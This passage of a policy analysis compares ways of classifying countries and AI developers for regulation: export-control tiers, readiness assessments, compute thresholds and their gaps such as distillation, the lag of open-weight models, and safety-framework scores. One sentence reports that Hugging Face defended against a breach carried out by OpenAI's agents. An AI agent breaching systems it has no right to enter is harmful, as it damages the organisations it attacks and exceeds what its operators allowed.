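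Companies from favoured countries could get a broader approval to build data centres around the world, but could put at most 25% of their computing power outside the favoured group and at most 7% in any one country outside it.

None of this took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). According to The Vanguard USA, the formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, in a new rule whose text says the old one "has never been enforced".

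The new rule drops the national caps and replaces the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips with narrower ones. Exports to about 40 countries already needed licences under older rules, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and officials added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because they saw a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only transactions between preapproved entities are exempt.

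The new rule also depends on who uses the chips. Under the data-centre control described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is the 12 million TPP mentioned above, or about 750 H100s. A data centre in Germany needs the same check as one in Malaysia if it rents that much to a Chinese company. Officials used to classify by where the chips are, and now classify mainly by where the customer's parent company is.

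### Countries that develop models and countries that deploy them

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, sort states as they sort companies, into developers and deployers. A company is a developer if it trains a general-purpose model, and a deployer if it adapts one to a particular use, such as drafting patient notes in a hospital. They think there may be only two to four genuine "developer states", and that most others are "deployer states". Between them is a grey zone of countries that host important intermediaries, or firms that change models so much that they might count as developers.

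Sorting countries by AI capability and readiness is meant to show a government which legal tools will work. Suppose a hospital in a small country uses an American model that gives dangerous advice. The country can write a law that covers the American developer, as the EU did with the AI Act, but it may never collect a fine because the developer's managers and bank accounts are abroad. It can more easily enforce conditions on how its own hospitals use AI, and if many countries set similar conditions, developers have a reason to meet them. Hacker and colleagues also mention requiring parts of the AI supply chain to be located in the country, as some governments do with data.

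This advice is useful even without an exact count of developer states. The companies on Sexton's May 2026 list of leading labs come from the United States, China and France, which fits the estimate of two to four. Bommasani and colleagues' March 2025 list had only American and Chinese companies. France's place depends on one firm, Mistral, so a foreign takeover could put France back among the deployers. Counting companies that have published safety frameworks would add South Korea, through Naver, and the United Arab Emirates, through G42.

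The line is also blurred for companies, which makes the grey zone hard to define. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model as a developer. That test is easy to apply, but Hacker and colleagues point out that a company can change a model's risks without spending much. They would instead ask whether the change makes the model significantly riskier, for example by removing its safety layers. Neither these tests nor the European Commission's one-third rule for modified models determines how many such companies a country needs to count as a developer state.

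The three countries on Sexton's list regulate AI very differently. France applies the EU AI Act. China has separate rules for generative AI services, labels on AI-generated content, human-like chatbots and AI agents, according to the World Internet Conference. The United States has state laws and a voluntary federal testing process. A country's status as a developer state is also a weak guide to how its companies behave, since the Future of Life Institute gave failing safety grades to one company from each of the three.

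### How the World Internet Conference grades readiness

The World Internet Conference assessed 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The answers determine the country's tier on each of 22 secondary indicators, which are grouped under six dimensions. The tiers are S (the highest), A, B, C and D. The assessment covers laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and actions such as investigations and emergency exercises from January 2024 to that date.

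A general cybersecurity law counts only if it explicitly covers AI, and passing a rule doesn't count as carrying it out. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, so one EU decision can improve all three countries' results. State and provincial laws can also count, so California's SB 53 could improve the result for the United States.

The table shows how often countries reached Tier S or A, which the researchers treat as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

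| Dimension | Indicators | Assessments in Tier S or A | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 4 | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Government resources and capacity to carry out policy (7) |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 3 | 44% | Monitoring risk signals (16) | Registering AI systems and detecting anomalies (6) |
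| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 4 | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 3 | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 4 | 34% | Safety research (11) | Limiting risks and controlling deployment (5) |
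| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 4 | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

About 39% of the 528 assessments (24 countries times 22 indicators) reached Tier S or A. The report's summary is generous in describing most countries as relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, since only about half of the assessments in that area reached the top two tiers. Just seven countries reached those tiers on the indicator that covers budgets, dedicated staff and oversight of the government's own AI use.

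Many governments have standards and a seat in international bodies but no good way to learn from incidents. Only six countries have stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and about 40% have stable arrangements for responding to them and reviewing the response. Misuse and crime, false information and failures in critical systems are reportedly already causing harm. Fast response and cross-border warnings matter most for those risks.

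High-income countries are better prepared overall, and the other two income groups have similar results, well below theirs. In the poorest group, the biggest weaknesses are in technical safety and accountability. Three countries are too few to support a general claim about poorer states, and the researchers do not extend the findings directly to countries outside the sample.

They also warn readers not to treat the assessment as a judgement or ranking of any country's ability to govern AI. One reason is that a "no" means the researchers found nothing in the sources they searched, and some governments publish less than others or have websites that are hard to access. The researchers don't combine the tiers into a score for each country. They do compare the "overall readiness" of income groups, which requires some combining but doesn't rank individual countries.

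### What grouping is good for

The 130 questions about 24 countries produce 3,120 answers. A minister or aid agency can't do much with these, but can use a finding such as "six of 24 countries have stable incident reporting". The Bureau of Industry and Security faced the same problem on a larger scale. If it had required a licence worldwide without grouping countries, its staff would have had to examine shipments to Japan as closely as shipments to places where smuggling was likely.

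Groups also help their members decide what to do next. A capped country knew that giving security assurances could raise its limit, and approved companies could see their limits through 2027. A government in Tier B for incident response can look up what Tier A requires.

Tiers can also guide where help goes. The World Internet Conference recommends low-cost evaluation tools, materials in local languages and long-term technical support for countries that lack them. If a donor can fund only one programme in the poorest group, these results are a reason to choose safety testing over another national strategy.

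Probably the best argument for published criteria is that officials will sort countries anyway. An export office with limited staff will always give some applications a closer look, and an aid agency will choose some countries over others. Published criteria let a country see why it is in a group and argue that it belongs in another. Without them, officials will probably rely on reputation and diplomatic ties, and nobody outside can check the result.

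The case for sorting countries into tiers is strongest when countries in the same tier need roughly the same treatment. The World Internet Conference publishes its sorting rules in enough detail to check whether this is true of its tiers.

### Seven ways into one Tier B

The indicator for emergency response, number 4.3, depends on six yes-or-no facts:

- 4.3.1: an emergency plan covers AI
- 4.3.2: agencies have explicit arrangements for coordinating a response
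- 4.3.3: the country has held emergency exercises with AI scenarios since 2024
- 4.3.4: it has handled actual AI incidents since 2024
- 4.3.5: there are reviews of past incidents, investigation reports or improvement measures
- 4.3.6: there are records of restoring systems or checking that fixes worked

Each country goes in the highest tier whose requirements it meets. Tier B requires a plan and at least one of coordination, exercises or handled incidents. Tier A also requires a plan, along with at least one of coordination, reviews or recovery records. In addition, it requires at least one of exercises or handled incidents. Tier S, the highest, requires everything Tier A does, plus reviews together with coordination or recovery records.

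Six facts can combine in 64 ways, and 28 of these meet the condition for Tier B. To count how many also meet Tier A, note that exercises and handled incidents can satisfy their part of the rule in three ways (either one or both), while coordination, reviews and recovery records can satisfy theirs in seven. Three times seven is 21, and every country that qualifies for S also qualifies for A. So 21 of the 28 move up, and seven remain in Tier B:

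| Plan covering AI, plus... | What the country still needs for Tier A |
|---|---|
| Coordination | Exercises or handled incidents |
| Coordination and reviews | Exercises or handled incidents |
| Coordination and recovery records | Exercises or handled incidents |
| Coordination, reviews and recovery records | Exercises or handled incidents |
| Exercises | Coordination, reviews or recovery records |
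| Handled incidents | Coordination, reviews or recovery records |
| Exercises and handled incidents | Coordination, reviews or recovery records |

The combinations with reviews or recovery records but no recent exercise or incident are probably rare. Even so, tier B includes both a country that has a plan and a coordinating office but has never tested them, and one that has run exercises and dealt with real incidents without proper coordination. A donor who saw only the letter B couldn't tell whether to pay for practice or organisation, but the table makes this clear.

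Tier B is one of the narrower tiers. By the same method, nine combinations end in Tier S, 12 in A, 28 in C and eight in D. Tier C includes both a country with only an emergency plan and a country that has coordination, exercises, handled incidents, reviews and recovery records but no emergency plan that covers AI.

Luck also affects whether a country is placed in A or B. A country with a plan and good coordination moves from B to A if it suffers an AI incident and handles it, while a country with the same institutions but no incident stays in B unless it holds an exercise.

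The same problem is more serious in the indicator for laws and policies. A country reaches Tier B if it has a bill before its legislature. A country with binding rules for all sectors and for general-purpose models is also in Tier B if it has not yet investigated or penalised anyone over a specific AI product. If the country with only a bill opens one investigation into a chatbot, it moves up to Tier A and counts as having relatively stable arrangements. There is good reason to reward enforcement, since a law that nobody applies may not protect anyone. But a reader can't tell from these tiers whether a country has binding AI law.

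### What an "emerging" group would contain

None of the three schemes has a tier called "emerging". The closest equivalent is probably the World Internet Conference's upper-middle-income group, which consists of Brazil, China, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Viet Nam. China stands out in this group because it is a developer state by almost any count, while the other seven have no company on either list of leading developers. The members also differ in access to computing power. China is under the strictest US chip controls, while Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand became subject to the new licence requirement only in November 2026.

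The capped group in the withdrawn US rule was no more uniform. Of the 24 countries in the readiness assessment, the rule favoured nine and capped 14, while China was under the embargo rules. The capped countries included high-income Israel, Singapore and Saudi Arabia alongside Ethiopia and Egypt. The favoured countries were more alike in income, but their AI laws differ. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, Japan has a law to promote AI, and the United States still has no general federal AI statute.

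Countries' AI talent is harder to compare using these schemes. One question in the readiness assessment is whether institutions in the country have published AI safety research since 2024, so a country with one paper gets the same "yes" as a country with a thousand. The assessment has no question about how many AI chips a country has. The US rule limited how many chips a country could buy but did not measure how many it already had. Calling a country "emerging" because it lacks chips or engineers would require other data.

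### Whether a tier has predicted anything

None of these schemes comes with evidence that a country's tier predicts what will happen there. The US government never enforced the chip caps, so nobody could observe whether they reduced smuggling. Hacker and colleagues make a legal argument about which rules a state can enforce but don't test it on a sample of states. The World Internet Conference found that richer countries tend to be better prepared, but this relates one classification to another and doesn't show that better-prepared countries suffer less harm.

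The 2026 licence list is only weak evidence in favour of the 2025 tiers, even though all five countries added to it had been in the capped group. Roughly 150 countries were capped and only 18 besides the United States were favoured, so five countries picked at random from the two groups would all be capped more than half the time. The list also reflects what officials thought about the risk of diversion, not how many chips were diverted.

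Incident counts would be a misleading test of the readiness tiers. Countries with good reporting systems record more incidents, so the best-prepared countries could easily look the most dangerous. A fairer test would take one problem that reaches many countries at about the same time, such as a security flaw in a popular AI agent, and compare how long each government took to warn people and confirm a fix. Researchers could do this with the August 2026 tiers if they used only later incidents, because a country may have earned its tier by handling an earlier one.

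## Which developers the legal lines catch and which they miss

The thresholds for developers are easier to test than the tiers for countries, because researchers have counted the models above them and measured how well some competing models perform. Defenders of a compute threshold expect the class of developers it covers to stay small enough for officials to supervise and to include those whose models could do severe harm. So far the number of companies looks manageable, but the number of models is growing quickly. It is much less certain that the dangerous models are the ones above the threshold.

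### Two forecasts of the number of models

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gave median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 released by the end of 2028. A month later, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

Kumar and Manning first projected the total compute the world will use for AI. An estimate based on chip supply showed it growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the training compute of past models had grown by a factor of 6.3 a year. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a growth factor of about 4.1 a year. They then assumed that training released models would take 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research experiments and answering users.

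Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Suppose developers spend 10^27 FLOP on released models in one year and the largest run takes 20% of that, or 2×10^26. Models within a factor of ten of that size then share about 9×10^26 FLOP. If they average 7×10^25 each, there are about 13. With the same proportions, there would be about five if the largest run took half the total, and about 51 if it took 5%.

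The share of training compute that the largest run will take is uncertain. In past years it was mostly between 10% and 50%, so Kumar and Manning drew it at random from roughly 5% to 50% in each of 1,000 simulations. They gave lower shares more weight because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. This uncertainty is one reason their 90% ranges are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

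Epoch AI instead started by projecting the size of the largest training run from how much a developer would spend on the biggest cluster, how much computing each dollar would buy and how long the run would last. It then assumed that the computing used to train other models, relative to the largest, would be distributed much as it was from 2010 to 2024, and that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year. Epoch AI calls a model notable if, for example, it is often cited, cost a lot to train or set a benchmark record.

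The table compares the forecasts for 10^26 FLOP, with Epoch AI's figures for the start of each year beside Kumar and Manning's for the end of the previous year.

| Date | Kumar and Manning, median (90% range) | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, conservative to aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 | – |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 | – |
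| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | – | – |
| End of 2029 | – | 235 | 61 to 528 |

In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and only about three models a year come near the frontier. In its aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030 and more than 50 models a year come near the frontier. Even in the conservative scenario, 61 models exceed 10^26 FLOP, an amount of compute that is record-breaking in 2025 but average in 2030 under Epoch AI's median forecast.

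The two forecasts agree fairly well up to the end of 2026, but both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% range. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so the check mainly shows that it can reproduce data it was fitted to. A slightly better test is 2024, which they left out of the fit. They estimated 23 models above 10^25, and Epoch AI had found 24, though they had set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

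Neither forecast directly counts the models that a law would cover. Kumar and Manning note that some models above 10^25 FLOP will be available only in China, and that the EU may not treat video generators as general-purpose models. But their figures could be too low, because a company that modifies someone else's model can acquire duties. The database also covers small models poorly. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and fewer than half were notable. As 10^25 falls further behind the frontier, the forecasts will miss more of the models above it.

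### A threshold that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examined a frontier-connected threshold, which would cover any model within a set distance of the largest training run to date. For example, a regulator might identify the largest run at the start of each quarter and apply the rules to every model in the next three months that used at least a tenth as much compute.

They expect this class to stay about the same size, with a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. This is because, as in the earlier example, if total training compute quadruples and the largest run still takes 20% of it, every model in the top group is four times as large and there are still about 13 of them. A narrower class, limited to models trained with at least about a third of the largest run's compute, would have six to eight new members a year, and one that went down to about a thirtieth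 would have 20 to 24.

In September 2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. One-tenth of that is 5×10^25, so the invented developers A and B would be in the class and C, at 4×10^25, would be just outside it.

A class of stable size is easier to staff for, but it may not be the right class. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. If it comes from the amount of compute, this rule drops models that are still dangerous, as a one-year lag does. The rule also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. The 90% range for 2028 is 7 to 35 models, so the size of even this class is uncertain.

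Governments could also keep the fixed threshold and hire more staff, while making the duties lighter for models that pose less risk. Kumar and Manning suggest this too, and it would suit the EU's approach of presuming risk and letting companies argue otherwise.

### The counts so far

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the newest of which date from mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median estimates were 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025, so 33 is about what they expected for mid-2025.

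Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 is at 4.6×10^26, and Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26 but says it could have used as little as 5×10^25. Eight more, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure because Epoch AI could not estimate their compute closely enough. Some of these may also be above 10^26.

Epoch AI found another 22 models that probably used less than 10^25 operations in training but may have used more. Developers often publish too little to calculate compute directly, so Epoch AI estimated it for many models from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9×10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5×10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that a model estimated at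 10^26 is over the threshold, but not that one estimated at 8×10^24 is under it.

There is less evidence for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. This fits Kumar and Manning's median, which adds 32 models during 2026. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

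Other evidence suggests slower growth. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and that a small number of organisations increasingly dominate the frontier. Epoch AI had assumed that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year, and Kumar and Manning had assumed that more developers would join the top group. If the trends in the Stanford report continue, Epoch AI's conservative scenario will be more accurate than its median one.

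Part of the fall may be due to incomplete data. Epoch AI warns that its database lags behind releases, because a small model can take a long time to gather enough citations or users to count as notable. Stanford HAI also reports that companies increasingly withhold the size of their models and training data, so more models may have no compute estimate. I expect later counts for the same year to be higher.

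### Companies are fewer than models

The 33 models come from only 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, Mistral, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu AI have two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each.

Forecasts of model numbers make the class of companies look larger than it will be, because they keep counting old models. A company that trains one model above the threshold every six months adds eight to the count in four years. So 165 models at the end of 2028 could come from a few dozen developers. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as future work.

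This matters more for the states than for the EU. The state laws place most duties on the developer, so a company with ten frontier models writes one safety framework. The EU ties more duties to each model, so a supervisor has to follow every new release, although a company can reuse much of its earlier work.

The two models with estimates above 10^26 FLOP come from xAI and Anthropic, so the states' class might have had only two confirmed members in mid-2025. It has probably grown since, because each of the five developers whose capacity Epoch AI estimated had far more chips at the end of 2025 than a 10^26 FLOP training run requires.

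The European Commission's letters to AI companies are the best recent clue to how many developers the EU's rules catch. In late August 2026 the Commission asked companies about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30, some of them Chinese, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026), in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*. The Commission did not name the companies, and receiving a letter does not put a company in the systemic-risk class. Still, officials seem to be watching about three times as many developers as are on Epoch AI's list.

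The EU's wider class of general-purpose models is harder to supervise. Every provider of such a model must publish a summary of its training data. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the research group AIAL found 39 summaries when enforcement began and thought that 20 more models should have had one. It left out models whose providers have until 2027. If AIAL is right, about a third of the models due to have a summary lacked one.

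The 10^25 threshold also catches most of the leading developers. The list of 12 includes five of the six companies that Sexton and Bommasani et al. both named as frontier developers. The sixth, DeepSeek, has no model on the list, although one could be among the 22 uncertain cases. Inflection and Aramco are on the list, though neither source named them as frontier developers. DeepSeek's absence is a bigger problem than a few unnecessary entries like these, since a company can answer an unnecessary letter.

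### Distillation

Developer D used distillation, the best-known way to make a capable model with relatively little compute. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains a smaller model, called the student, to produce similar answers.

This works because a teacher's answers are better training material than most text on the internet. A web page might give only the answer to a maths problem, while a teacher can write out every step, for a million problems of the kind the student needs to practise. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. After "The capital of Australia is", a web page has only one next word, but the teacher might give 92% to "Canberra" and 5% to "Sydney", so the student also learns which mistakes are nearly right.

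Most of the compute behind the student's ability went into the teacher's training run, which doesn't count towards the student's total. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing a model in this way can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and recommends that regulators take this into account. Developer D's 5×10^24 FLOP would then count as up to 5×10^25, which is above the EU threshold but still below the states' threshold.

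The EU AI Act partly covers distillation, because Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. It doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model, though, and Pistillo and Villalobos say the Act is unclear about cases in which the teacher is below the threshold.

### Three other gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos describe three more ways a model can gain ability without crossing a threshold. State laws passed since they wrote have closed one of these gaps.

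| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Position under current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once the extra training reaches 14.4% of the original compute | The EU and the states count a developer's own fine-tuning |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it, instead of starting again | 20% to 76% less training compute | No adjustment for the saving |
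| More compute per answer | Lets the model reason for longer or try many answers | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Not counted |

Fine-tuning is the gap that the state laws closed, since President Biden's executive order had not made clear whether the extra compute counted.

Model expansion could still affect the states' threshold. A developer expanding an existing model would need between 2.4×10^25 and 8×10^25 FLOP to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. That whole range is above the EU threshold and below the states'.

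In theory, extra compute per answer is the largest gap in the legal lines. *Beyond Training* (2026), which builds on Pistillo and Villalobos's list, gives a similar figure: a capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. But the user pays for the extra compute in every answer. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one that uses 100 to 1,000 times as much compute costs $1 to $10. For maths and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos think developers can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but each answer would then need 100,000 to a million times the usual compute and cost $1,000 to $10,000.

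No company could run a popular chatbot at those prices, but a criminal group that wanted one working attack on a bank might well pay them. So this gap matters little for harms from mass use and much more for rare, severe misuse, which the state laws mainly address.

All these figures are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos, who call for more precise work, took them from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes. The savings also can't be multiplied together, because a student model already trained with a good teacher model may gain less from another technique.

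People disagree about whether to call these techniques loopholes. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that a compute threshold rewards companies for getting under it without making their models any safer. But every developer wants to save compute, so a regulator can't infer from the use of these techniques, or of better algorithms, that a company was avoiding the law. The motive hardly matters for public safety, since the model is just as capable either way.

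### How long the gap lasts

A threshold can miss capable models and still be useful if those models are far behind the leaders, because officials would have time to study each new danger before it spread. The best evidence on this concerns open-weight models. Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag by how much earlier a closed model first scored as well.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What they compared | Lag |
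|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May | General capability since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 on cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | GLM-5.3 on a cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 93 days; 177 days |

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the two groups on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month lag was slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had estimated in October 2025.

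The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite trend on cyberattacks. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model from February 2026. On longer exercises, in which a model attacks a simulated network, it matched one from November 2025. Earlier open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind. But in April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before then. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, later found a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, though they used different tests.

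*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. On 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177. All four sources put the lag between three and seven months, and together they show no clear trend.

An open-weight developer isn't necessarily below a threshold. Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and Amazon has far more chips than a start-up. A small company that trains its own model from scratch could be much further behind than these figures suggest, but if it adapts the best open-weight model instead, it is only as far behind as that model. The lag is therefore a fair estimate for anyone with enough computing power to run the model, whether or not any law covers them.

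California's Department of Technology will recommend new definitions once a year, and the FRONTIER Act would require a review every two years. With downloadable models three to seven months behind closed ones, a capability that first appears in a closed model just after a review will probably be available for download well before the next review.

A model that lags by a few months can still be much less capable. The US government's testing body, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still "significantly less capable" than the best closed American models. Rules for the leading companies would have covered the most dangerous hacking tools at that time and given defenders a head start of a few months.

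How much open models help with defense depends on who is defending. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

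Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak evidence about severe risk, because three months is a short time and a poll of adults would not detect an attempted attack on a water utility.

### Tests that would settle the dispute

To find out whether a threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones, researchers would have to run the same dangerous-capability tests on models just above and just below it, because model counts can't show this.

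Suppose someone tests 20 models on each side of 10^25 FLOP to see whether they can carry out a serious cyberattack. If six models above the threshold can and none below it can, the threshold causes 14 unnecessary reviews but misses no dangerous models. Heim and Koessler would accept that result, since they want compute to serve only as a first filter. If six above and five below can, the threshold misses five of the 11 dangerous models in the sample.

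Researchers should also test models far below the threshold. If the dangerous ones are all between 5×10^24 and 10^25, officials could fix the problem by lowering the threshold. If some are at 10^23, a threshold low enough to include them would cover hundreds of models, most of them harmless, and regulators would do better to test for capability directly.

The tests would have to give every model the same budget for each answer, then repeat the comparison with a much larger budget. A model that fails with a dollar's worth of compute might succeed with a thousand dollars' worth, and a determined attacker could spend that much. The sample should include both distilled and ordinarily trained models, so that researchers can see whether distillation passes on dangerous skills as effectively as exam performance.

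AISI and CAISI already run tests of this kind on individual models. Researchers would also need each model's training compute, which developers increasingly keep private. The European Commission is in the best position to get it, because providers must notify the Commission when a model passes 10^25, and it can ask other developers for their figures. It could then publish the results by range of compute, without naming any company.

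## How much developers in the same class differ in safety practice

Even when a class includes the right developers, they may not behave alike. Three teams have scored AI companies on safety, and companies with the same label often received very different scores. How much this matters depends on what the label is for.

### Duties by role, or a reason to inspect

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, argue that a company's duties should fit its role. They studied the 16 companies that signed safety commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight promises, although some train large models and others mainly sell software that uses such models. The promise to guard the weights of unreleased models, for example, means little for a company that trains no models.

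They recommend writing commitments either for a named company or for one layer of the supply chain, with a clear list of the companies in that layer. They point to the 2024 White House commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms.

Of the invented developers, A keeps its model on its own servers, so it can watch for misuse and close a criminal's account. If D publishes its weights, it can no longer monitor users, and testing before release is its main chance to prevent harm. C earns most of its money from other software, but if it builds A's model into a product for hospitals, it will hear about failures there before A does. Classifying the three companies by compute and revenue doesn't take these differences into account.

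The opposing view is that a class only needs to identify which developers officials should examine. Heim and Koessler's compute filter works this way. Similarly, bank supervisors inspect banks with more than $250 billion in assets partly because some are run badly. On this view, wide differences within a class are a reason to inspect its members individually, not to abolish the class. Roles are also hard to assign. Google trains models, rents out computing power and runs consumer apps, so it would need several sets of duties.

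The two views conflict less than they seem to, because each suits different consequences of a label. When a label leads to an inspection, differences among its members do little harm. They matter more when the label imposes the same safeguard on every member, when it exempts everyone outside the class, or when the public takes it to mean "responsible". The three state laws fall in between, because they require each large frontier developer to follow a safety framework that it writes itself. Two members of the class can therefore be legally bound to quite different commitments.

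### Twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues measured how different those documents are. They marked the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings:

- identifying risks
- analysing and evaluating them
- treating them, through security and safeguards
- governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them

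One criterion is whether the framework states how much risk the company will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from biological weapons. A framework scores 0% if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if the approach is exemplary. A promise that the company "will" act scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" acting. One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores.

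In an assessment of developers' safety practices, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation. Still, a company that adopted the best-scoring practice on every criterion would score 54%.

Stelling and colleagues call Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta the "frontier five" because these companies had the most capable models at the time. The table uses the published scores to compare them with the other seven companies. Its last column shows in how many of the 35 possible pairs of a frontier company and another company the frontier company scored higher. If the label were unrelated to the scores, we would expect a count of about 17 or 18.

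| Heading | Frontier five, average | Other seven, average | Pairs won by the frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 25% | 11% | 35 of 35 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 24% | 12% | 35 of 35 |
| Risk treatment | 26% | 17% | 24 of 35 |
| Risk governance | 25% | 20% | 19 of 35 |
| Overall | 25% | 15% | 29 of 35, with one tie |

Under the first two headings, every frontier company scored higher than every non-frontier company. Companies score well under these headings if they have thought about what a powerful model might do, and companies that build such models have more reason to think about it.

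On governance, Google DeepMind scored 12%, Meta 15% and xAI 16%, all below the median of 20%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 38%, higher than every frontier company except Anthropic. It was the only one of the twelve companies with a formal risk committee of managers. OpenAI scored well for its internal safety advisory group, but its leaders can decide without the group.

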